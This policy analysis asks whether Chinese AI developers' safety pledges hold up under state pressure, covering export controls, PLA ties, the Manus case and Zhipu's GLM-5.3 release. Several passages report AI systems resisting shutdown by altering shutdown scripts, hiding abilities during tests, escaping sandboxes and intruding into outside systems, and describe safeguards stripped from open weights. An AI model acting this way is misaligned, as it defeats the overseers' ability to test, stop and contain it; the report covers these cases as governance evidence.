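On 16 January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments, the US Commerce Department added it and nine related companies to the Entity List. The department explained its decision in one sentence, saying that these companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" (Federal Register, 2025). It cited no contract, customer or product. In the same notice, the department was more specific about an eleventh company, which it accused of helping to develop lithography technology for Chinese chip factories.

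To list a company, American officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They don't have to publish those facts. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds a company by majority vote and can remove it only by unanimous vote. Zhipu's listing is evidence that officials in several departments thought they had a case against it, but outsiders can't judge how good the case was.

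Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis". In the statement, which Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces, the company promised to keep to "the highest safety standards" and described its business and consumer products, but did not say whether it had military customers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence responded to its own listing two months later in almost the same terms, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). A company would have as much reason to issue such a denial whether or not it had PLA contracts, so the denial is weak evidence.

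*Red Lines*, a CNAS report published in June (Remler 2026), attributes Zhipu's listing to its closeness to the government and its revenue from state-owned enterprises. But the Commerce Department's stated reason was military, and selling a chatbot to a state-owned company is different from selling one to the PLA.

The listing may also have weakened Zhipu's pledge. By default, the department refuses a licence for any controlled export to Zhipu, and the restrictions extend to some foreign-made goods that contain American technology. Losing its American suppliers lowers R, the loss Zhipu would suffer abroad from breaking its promise to foreign governments. Kania and Laskai had recommended policies that would give Chinese companies with global ambitions a reason to avoid military work, and sanctions can do that for companies that still hope to escape them.

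### DeepSeek and the larger companies

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this went beyond the PLA's use of DeepSeek's published models. The official added that procurement records of the PLA and related organisations mentioned the company more than 150 times, and that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official spoke anonymously and Reuters could not verify the records, according to NDTV's reprint of the report, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its privacy practices or its chips.

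If the official was right about the technology services, they would be real cooperation. The 150 mentions are much weaker evidence of cooperation, because a PLA laboratory that wants a server with DeepSeek's model installed has to name the model, no matter who sells the server. The official also described the support as willing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing had to order it.

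John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote in a letter citing Nvidia documents that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). The Department of Homeland Security has barred DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, but its stated reason is that DeepSeek's servers are in China and Chinese authorities could gain access to American data. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

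DeepSeek was still not on the Entity List in June 2026, but Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had already approved adding it and that the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. Whether a company is on the list depends partly on diplomacy, so neither its presence nor its absence establishes what the company has done.

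Washington has applied the military label to larger AIIA signatories too. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reported that Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the Pentagon's description of them as "Chinese military companies". There is some older evidence of military work by Baidu. Kania and Laskai cited reports that its joint laboratory with CETC had worked on AI for command and control. For Alibaba, they mentioned cloud services for data centres connected with military-civil fusion and a vice president who took part in a military conference on big data.

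American claims about military-civil fusion have a mixed record. The first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok partly for being an "active" participant in fusion, but it produced little evidence of harm to national security, according to CNAS (2021). The same article noted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military.

### A contract, a download and an order

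A company that sells a system to the PLA knows its customer and has at least formally agreed to the sale. A PLA laboratory doesn't need the developer's consent to download published weights, and the developer may never learn what the laboratory did with them. Either can happen without anyone giving the company an order.

Remler's report sometimes conflates companies' cooperation with the military and the military's use of their models. He claims that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse when the party asks, though he grants that practical friction slows the military's adoption of civilian technology. But his evidence about Alibaba and DeepSeek is mostly about use. He cites procurement data indicating that the PLA is adopting their models, in some cases for intelligence tasks, and patents from Beihang University, a close partner of the PLA, for using DeepSeek's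 model to improve the decisions of drone swarms. The university could have downloaded the model for free and done that work without DeepSeek's involvement.

He then argues that AI developers are increasingly implicated in military-civil fusion because private suppliers made up 70% of all organisations that won AI-related contracts. That figure, from CSET, covers only the 338 organisations with two or more contracts. Many of the private ones are small companies selling drones or simulators, so the figure is weak evidence about the seven large developers his report discusses.

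The same report includes an example of how little a model's use can reveal about its developer. Remler cites Anthropic's finding that a likely Chinese hacking group had used Claude to run an almost fully automated cyber campaign. The group's use of Claude doesn't show that Anthropic takes orders from Beijing, even though Claude's weights aren't public.

The American allegations and the procurement data are evidence of association with the PLA. This evidence is stronger for iFlytek Digital, whose contracts are on record, than for Zhipu, where it is secret. None of the officials or researchers has pointed to an order that made an AI developer work for the PLA. A developer that lost its licences or state customers after turning down military work, or that took on military work at an obvious loss, would be better evidence of state direction. Remler may still be right about what would happen if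 the party insisted, but his case rests on China's laws and political system, and the PLA's use of a model doesn't strengthen it.

### What military customers mean for a safety pledge

Neither the Seoul Commitments nor the AIIA Commitments forbids sales to a military, so a signatory can sell to the PLA without breaking them. American signatories also have defence contracts. Military work alone does not show that the pledges are worthless.

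A military customer is unlikely to stop a company from testing its models for most of the dangerous abilities that the pledges address. A contract for translation software gives a PLA officer no reason to care whether the developer checks if its model could help someone make a pathogen. Commanders also have reasons to want systems that stay under control. Beijing Jiaotong University won a PLA contract to build a module for analysing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, together with an environment for verifying the results. McFaul and colleagues think the purpose was probably to assess how robust certain systems are.

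A military customer might well want a model without its usual refusals, since an army has limited use for one that won't discuss weapons. The developer could supply a special version and keep the safeguards for everyone else. This would be acceptable under the Seoul text if the special version stayed below the company's thresholds.

A company's safety commitments could conflict with military demand when it decides to withhold a capability, especially hacking. The PLA has already published requests for cyber defence, target acquisition and deepfake tools, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Remler judged that leading Chinese models could help with individual stages of a cyberattack but needed human guidance for complex ones, and that they might pass that point during 2026. A company that withheld a model because of its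 hacking ability would be denying it to the PLA, the customer with the most obvious use for it.

Suppose Zhipu did so and a PLA unit offered to pay for private access. Accepting would break the Seoul promise. Zhipu's main reason to accept would probably be fear of offending the military, since many of its customers belong to the state. The money would matter less. At the average published value for private suppliers, about $170,000, one contract would bring in less than 1% of Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2025, though secret contracts may be far larger. The offer therefore adds a little to G in the earlier inequality and possibly a lot to P.

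A developer that publishes the weights of its best models will rarely have to decide whether to give them to the PLA, which can download them like anyone else. DeepSeek has mostly released its models this way, so the PLA has no need to order it to hand one over, and DeepSeek's record doesn't show how the company would respond to such an order.

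## What Beijing has told AI companies to do, and how they responded

Beijing has given AI companies many public instructions, and a few more have leaked, but no known order has made a Chinese AI developer work for the military. How these instructions bear on a safety pledge depends on what the company promised. Some pledges cover things the state already requires, so the company would have to do them anyway. Others cover matters on which the state has given no instruction, so the company decides. In a few cases, officials may want something that a pledge rules out.

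### What the state already requires

Under China's July 2023 generative AI rules, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public, if the service could influence public opinion. The assessment includes asking the model questions and checking that its answers comply with Chinese law, including the limits on political speech. A promise to test models before release therefore overlaps with what the regulator already requires. The overlap is small for the dangers that the Seoul Commitments address, because testing a model's answers about Chinese politics reveals little about whether it could help someone culture a pathogen.

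The CAC affected companies' behaviour even before the rules took effect. According to a September 2026 Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules. They released several major products once the rules applied that August. This is good evidence that Chinese developers will hold back a product they badly want to sell when officials prefer them to wait, but it doesn't show whether they would wait on their own initiative.

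More recent instructions concern AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by agents, intervene, block it and recover from it. They should also guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms, and users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. The 2025 edition of the AIIA pledge had dropped an earlier reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents, so government policy now goes further on this subject than the pledge.

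China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. How much it reduces severe risks will depend on whether it covers the underlying model or only the finished product. That will be unclear until the drafters publish a text.

### What Framework 3.0 adds on loss of control

The fullest official statement on AI escaping human control is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The first edition, in September 2024, already covered the possibility that AI could obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of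 "preventing loss of control".

The third edition relies much less on hypothetical scenarios. It cites reports of models that refused to stop after a shutdown instruction and altered or disabled the shutdown script, and of others that hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help to improve themselves, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what humans can foresee and control. The fifth principle calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

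Much of this could appear in a Western company's safety framework. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, similarly urged particular vigilance on 1 September over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real production systems. So the critics' claim that the Chinese state is indifferent to catastrophic risk is out of date, at least as a description of what officials write.

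The framework is guidance, however, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. It makes innovation and development the first priority and proposes room for error under regulatory supervision. It also lists foreign export controls among the same risks as deceptive models, which suggests that several parts of the government contributed to the list or at least had an interest in it. The framework calls for grading risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and for matching measures to the grade. That is similar in spirit to the Seoul promise on thresholds, but Seoul asks each company to make the promise about its own models.

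Reuters contrasted the Chinese approach with calls in the West to slow or pause the most capable models until safeguards improve. Since early 2026, Beijing has instead pushed companies in every industry to adopt AI. So officials who express worry about loss of control in writing might still be unhappy if a leading developer stopped work on its best model.

### The first duties tied to capability

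The 2023 rules apply to services for the public, the 2026 companion rules to chatbots that imitate people, and the agent policy to agents. Until 16 October 2026, China's binding rules seem to have governed applications and imposed no duties based on a model's capabilities.

On that day the commerce ministry and the science and technology ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. They also required exporters to register any export of these technologies with the commerce ministry until the revised catalogue takes effect. This applied immediately, including to deals already under way.

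For large models the proposal sets three alternative thresholds, which the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examined in detail. A model's core technology, including its weights, source code and training methods, falls under the controls if the model meets any one of them:

- Training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform.
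- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model is at a "global leading level", which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

ChinaTalk reported that as of 20 October no released Chinese model had come near the computing threshold, which also appears in a 2023 American executive order and in California's law on frontier AI. The largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. None came from the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments, though ChinaTalk expected Zhipu's next release to pass 2 trillion. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

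The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing ones often disagree. Safety is one of the listed qualities, so a developer might need an export licence partly because its model was among the safest in the world. Officials probably wanted the rule to cover anything valuable, and there is no reason to think they meant to discourage safety work.

The table lists the main instruments and their status in early December 2026.

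| Instrument | Status | What brings a company under it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Binding | Offering a service to the public in China |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy in force | Developing agents |
| National standard for agent safety | In drafting; mandatory once issued | Agents, details unknown |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Developing, deploying or using AI |
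| Export registration (October 2026) | Binding | Exporting a listed technology, including models above a capability threshold |
| Revised export catalogue | Proposal | The same technologies |

So the claim about applications is no longer strictly true, but the new duty has little to do with the promises made at Seoul. Companies must state on the registration form who will receive the technology, what they will use it for and how secret it is. They do not have to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, limit its abilities or stop training it. A company that kept a dangerous model inside China and let Chinese customers use it freely would not have to register it.

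Companies still largely decide these matters themselves, so a sincere pledge can still make a difference. The state may later regulate these areas, since earlier voluntary pledges by Chinese industry fed into binding rules, and companies may already be following the framework because they expect the same to happen again. The framework could also help a safety team, because one of its principles calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and development. A company that wanted to withhold a model could cite that principle to an official who asked why.

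### The talks on overseas access

On 8 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month discussing whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models (published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). It said that the commerce ministry led the meetings, and that those attending included officials from the National Development and Reform Commission and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. One source said that officials had also raised the possibility of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and of restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

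Three people described the talks on condition of anonymity, and neither the ministries nor the companies answered Reuters' questions. The scope was still open, and the sources could not say whether any limits would ever take effect. Two of them gave a motive, which was fear that Washington might turn Anthropic's Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, against China. (Washington had itself ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreigners away from its most advanced models.)

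In October, three months later, the same ministry proposed controls on the export of advanced models and did not exempt weights. This supports the outline of this account and makes Reuters' sources more credible on the points that remain unconfirmed, though it does not establish those points. The proposal was milder than the July talk had suggested. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an online service. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would have streamlined procedures such as automatic licences.

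The companies may have influenced this. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, as saying that departments had worked on the revision since the first half of the year and had taken industry feedback. Companies had won similar concessions on the 2023 rules. But officials often discuss more than they intend to do, and the July list of options was not a draft that they later weakened.

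Comments on Beijing's draft revision of its technology export catalogue closed on 15 November, but it was still a proposal on 3 December, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The draft would prohibit the export of 6 AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The registration requirement already in force is separate and is not a licence. It is meant to let the ministry learn what companies are exporting and head off risks. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the range of activities that companies must register as unsettled.

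### How companies answered the registration rule

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within about a week. Yuyuantantian announced on 22 or 23 October that both had finished the process, along with the procedures for open release and for licensing their models abroad. News reports called this an approval, which overstates what registration is. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) noted that the announcement named no model versions, destination countries or documents. MiniMax told Reuters that it had registered "some recently released and forthcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, but the only source for DeepSeek's registration is state media.

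DeepSeek's registration is curious, because none of its models had reached 2 trillion parameters. It may have registered because its models rank in a global top ten, because a larger one was on the way, or to be safe. The form covers exports made without a contract, which probably refers to open releases, and each company judges for itself whether it has anything to report. A company that isn't sure will register, so officials get more cooperation than the text requires.

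Companies were already holding back before there were written rules, without being ordered to. The financial news service 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quoted the founder of a Chinese start-up that sells AI to foreign businesses. He said that smaller companies had previously had to guess where the limits lay, and had held back much of their business abroad to avoid risk. This is one unnamed founder's account, and he may have wanted to praise the new rules, but it describes a kind of state influence that would not appear in contract notices or share registers.

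### Which way the export controls push a safety pledge

A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", citing attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups. Taken at face value, this rationale is similar to the Seoul signatories' promise to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Chinese legal experts came even closer to that promise at a roundtable in May, when they suggested barring the public release of the most sensitive frontier models or restricting them to use within China. If Beijing adopted that idea, a Chinese company that wanted to withhold such a model's weights would have legal support.

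China would prohibit companies from exporting AI tools that write malicious code, evade detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. But the prohibition would not stop a developer from building such a tool or supplying it to a Chinese security agency. A Seoul signatory's promise not to deploy a model applies to customers everywhere, including those in Beijing. Both measures restrict supplying foreign hackers, but the promise may well conflict with what the state wants when the hackers are Chinese.

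The new rules could also make a pledge harder to keep. ChinaTalk noted that companies have a reason to rush out models that exceed the thresholds, because technology made public before the catalogue becomes final will fall outside it. Rushing would probably leave less time for testing. A developer that wanted a foreign safety institute to examine a model's weights before release might also have to register the transfer as an overseas licence. This obstacle looks modest, since testing through an online service remains free of controls and the ministry has proposed automatic licences for cross-border joint research.

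A larger change is that officials now learn about models earlier. MiniMax registered models it had not yet released. If the company later decided that one of them crossed a safety threshold and withheld it, the ministry would already know about the model and might ask why it had not been released.

Zhou Hongyi, whose security company 360 signed the AIIA Commitments, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos, the kind of model that security officers would most want to get from an unwilling developer. Zhou sells security products to the government and has a commercial interest in the idea. None of the reports about 2026 describes officials pressing a company to release or hand over a model that it was holding back.

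### Manus

Beijing's clearest order to an AI company in 2026 concerned the sale of Manus, an AI agent made by Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in Beijing in 2022. AFP's *Caught between great powers* (2026) describes how the company tried to leave China after the American investor Benchmark Capital led a funding round in May 2025. It laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core people to Singapore and blocked Chinese users. A source told AFP that the main reason was an American investigation of Benchmark's investment, so the American government may have been the first to push Manus out of China.

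Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it would buy Manus for a reported $2 billion. Within weeks, the commerce ministry began examining whether the deal fell under China's export controls, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *메타, 마누스 인수 최종 무산···중국 ‘AI 기술 유출 우려’에 끝내 제동*. News reports in March said that the authorities had stopped two of the founders, who lived in Singapore, from leaving China. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission used 2021 rules on foreign investment to prohibit the deal and told the parties to withdraw.

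Meta maintained that the purchase was legal, but it gave way. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus told its users that the separation was necessary "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*). The company was independent again by September. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that its ownership was still unsettled and that talks could make Tencent its largest shareholder.

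Butterfly Effect had signed neither the Seoul Commitments nor the AIIA Commitments, and the order did not concern any safety practice. The case is still some of the best evidence about P, the penalty for refusing the government. The founders faced restrictions on their own movements, and the pressure reached a company that had moved its headquarters, staff and customers abroad. That fits the Swedish lawyers' view that, under the Intelligence Law, registering a company overseas does little to put it beyond Beijing's reach. The October registration rule now covers such cases directly by requiring a company to register before control of its technology passes to a foreign owner.

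Reuters' sources said the authorities had also conducted export-control investigations into other AI start-ups that moved abroad. The sources did not name the companies, and no outcome seems to have become public. Manus did not name the government it was obeying even though its case was widely known, so a company that received a private instruction would presumably say less.

### Tang Jie's memo and open releases

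A few days after Reuters described the July meetings, Bloomberg obtained an internal memo by Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu. Tang wrote that frontier AI should stay open to everyone, and that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, noted that the timing was awkward because Zhipu had attended the meetings where officials discussed the opposite.

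Tang's memo is a sign that Zhipu has views of its own on a question where the government was leaning the other way. It is a weaker sign than a public protest would have been, because Tang was writing to his staff, and nothing in the accounts suggests that he told the ministry it was wrong or expected outsiders to read the memo. Officials had not yet decided anything, so he was not defying them. Openness is also how Zhipu finds customers abroad, so Tang would have a commercial reason to defend it whether or not he believed the argument about security.

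Tang's argument has some merit. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. But Framework 3.0 lists removable safeguards among the risks of open models, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Tang's position is also hard to reconcile with the halt promise that Zhipu signed at Seoul, unless the company decides whether to halt before it publishes the weights. In that respect, Beijing's caution about open models could be better for safety than Zhipu's independence.

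Chinese developers kept releasing open models while officials deliberated. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 under an open licence before the July report. Moonshot, with a model well above the proposed parameter threshold, was among the year's successes. These releases can't show whether developers would resist if officials objected, because officials welcomed them. The October proposal exempts models that are already public, and Yuyuantantian, a state media account, told companies to carry on selling abroad "as usual". It also said that foreign users hoped more Chinese open models would follow DeepSeek's and MiniMax's.

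### What the known cases can show

Alibaba and Tencent's reported refusal to share loan data, Didi's paper printouts and Manus's move abroad suggest that companies push back more than the critics expect. But Didi's later fine and the collapse of Manus's sale suggest that this works less well once senior officials care about the result.

Such disputes are a poor guide to how often companies resist, however, because a quarrel is far more likely to reach a newspaper than a phone call that ends in agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials make 100 informal requests, and that companies quietly comply with 90 and resist 10. If half of the disputes become public and 2% of the quiet cases do, readers will hear of 5 disputes and about 1.8 cases of compliance. Resistance then makes up

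5 / (5 + 1.8) ≈ 74%

of the cases that anyone knows about, although companies resisted only 10% of the time. The bias weakens any defence of Chinese pledges that rests on a list of brave exceptions. It doesn't help the critics much either, since a request that nobody records could as easily concern training data or hiring as the release of a dangerous model.

The accounts of the July meetings come from anonymous sources, who may have worked for companies that hoped to stop the restrictions by exposing them, or for officials who wanted to test the reaction abroad. Either motive could have led them to make the plans sound firmer than they were. The public documents from October are much better evidence, and they mainly record Beijing's decisions about who outside China may have its companies' technology.

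Registration could eventually produce the kind of case that is missing, in which a company holds back a model the state was willing to let it release. If a company registered an unreleased model, officials raised no objection, and the company then withheld the model because it crossed a threshold the company had published for its own tests, outsiders would know that the decision was the company's.

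## Whether Chinese developers have done what they pledged

There are no reports yet of a Chinese developer permanently withholding a finished model because it crossed a safety threshold the company had published. But the pledges also include smaller promises, such as publishing a safety framework and disclosing safety measures, and outsiders can check some of these without waiting for a company to come into conflict with its government.

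### The frameworks due before Paris

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI each pledged to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. None had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, lists twelve companies that had published one by then, all of them signatories of the Seoul Commitments and none of them Chinese. Press reports from the second half of 2026 on Chinese safety policies don't mention a framework from any of the three, so the documents are probably still overdue.

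Five other signatories also fell short. Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. If the eight companies that fell short were a random draw from the twenty signatories, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among them is

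C(8,3) / C(20,3) = 56 / 1,140 ≈ 5%

This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the three companies have more in common than being Chinese. All are start-ups, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined late. However, Magic is also a start-up that joined just as late, and it did publish.

There is no sign that Beijing stopped the three from publishing. It has little reason to object to a document about pathogens and cyberattacks, and DeepSeek published one in December 2026 without any reported trouble. Neglect is a more likely explanation. Zhipu has the weakest excuse, since by the summer of 2026 it was raising billions of Hong Kong dollars and comparing its newest model with Anthropic's best. Critics argue that the state would make companies break their pledges, but these companies seem to have broken one on their own. This is evidence about their sincerity, but only weak evidence about whether they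 are independent of the state.

Publishing a framework doesn't prove much either. Every Seoul signatory had made the halt promise, but METR found that only nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and only eight set conditions for halting development. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewers thought that the fuller frameworks of five Western companies still had "weak teeth". Some had no numerical thresholds or independent audits, or left it unclear who makes the decision.

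### What companies disclose about their tests

The fourteen companies that signed only the AIIA Commitments never promised a framework. CAICT asked signatories for progress reports so it could compile best practices, but such a compilation can show what the most diligent signatories do without revealing which ones did nothing.

According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 to measure public disclosure of safety results. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy, resistance to misuse or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that a company had trained or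 tested a model for safety.

| Releases by the nine companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| Published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no such result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

(The fourth row is the total minus the other rows.) Of the 31 results, 22 came out after launch. For an open-weight model, that is too late to affect the most important decision, whether to publish the weights.

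The count Reuters reported is a poor measure of how many companies broke the AIIA Commitments. It looks bad for the pledge because seven of the nine companies signed, counting ByteDance through its cloud business. But the count begins in 2021, more than three years before the signing, so it includes many models that no promise covered. It also gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship. The signatories promised to disclose their safety measures, which a company could do without publishing a test score for each model. Reuters did not report how the disclosures were spread over time or among companies, and either would have shown whether signing made a difference.

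The report does not compare Chinese developers with American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but their percentage might also be low if every small model they ever released were counted. A narrower finding is stronger because it concerns the models that matter most. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, which any one company could have disproved by publishing a single report.

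SemiAnalysis accepts that companies may have tested in private, and there is some evidence that DeepSeek did. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*, 2025). Less than three months later, Transformer complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the company did not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it. Both reports could be right, since outsiders can't tell private testing from no testing. The Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades overall in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*. The index relies heavily on published policies, so it marks down secretive companies whatever they do in private. The grades are therefore better evidence that the companies disclose little than that they are reckless.

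State rules explain some of the silence. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities but not to the public. He notes that American law has no comprehensive federal disclosure requirement either. Beijing also regulates how companies disclose software flaws. Zhipu had kept a public list of vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, all of which it said were already public. It then removed the list, and it now says on its website that future findings will be released through state vulnerability databases.

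Colville takes this as proof that the government can block disclosure even when a company wants to disclose. He is probably right about software vulnerabilities, though Zhipu may have acted out of caution and without an order. But the case concerns flaws in other people's software, which most countries want handled carefully, so it doesn't show that officials would stop a company from publishing how dangerous its own model is. Chinese technical papers do report some embarrassing behavior by the developers' own models, including agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed and agents that crashed internal systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment, and a reader can't tell whether that is because it hasn't happened.

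### Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, claiming that it rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, and held back the weights on safety grounds. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news summary, reports that an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety to justify delaying the release of weights. The researcher thought the delay showed that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

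The delay lasted little more than a month at most, since the weights were public by 17 September, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of the model. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Zhipu's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies. Those copies keep the training, but anyone who has the weights can undo it.

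CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to that point, and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. In one Anthropic test, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to turn browser flaws into working attacks, against 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). People published versions with weakened safeguards within days of the launch. In a version that Anthropic altered, the refusal rate on two of three sets of harmful requests fell from above 90% to 3% or less, while the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

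Anthropic sells a competing product and keeps its weights private, so it gains if governments come to see open models as dangerous. But it would look worse than any other company if its figures were wrong, because anyone with the hardware, including Zhipu, can repeat the tests. Its findings broadly match CAISI's, though both organisations are American.

These results make it hard to see what the delay achieved for the weights themselves. It may have helped defenders by giving them a few weeks to use the hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers had an unrestricted copy. Nobody can tell whether the eventual release broke Zhipu's Seoul promise, because Zhipu has never published the thresholds that the promise depends on. Without a published framework, outsiders can neither fault the company for breaking the halt clause nor credit it for keeping it.

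Zhipu may also have had other reasons to wait. While the weights were unavailable, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to pay Zhipu for access, so a short delay could bring in money. The company had also attended that summer's talks on overseas access to Chinese models, and may have thought a cautious release was wise afterward. Tang Jie, the Zhipu founder who defended open models in July, was less worried about safety than the delay suggests. The Korean news site OhmyNews quotes his view that until models reach true artificial general intelligence, the safety questions under discussion may still be "low-level" ones. The delay is therefore weak evidence of Zhipu's sincerity, although it is the best single action that any of the three Chinese Seoul signatories can cite.

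### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has published the most detailed safety document from a Chinese developer. The 12-page document, released on 3 December 2026, summarises its policy on "systemic risk", its term for the severe risks that other companies call frontier risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

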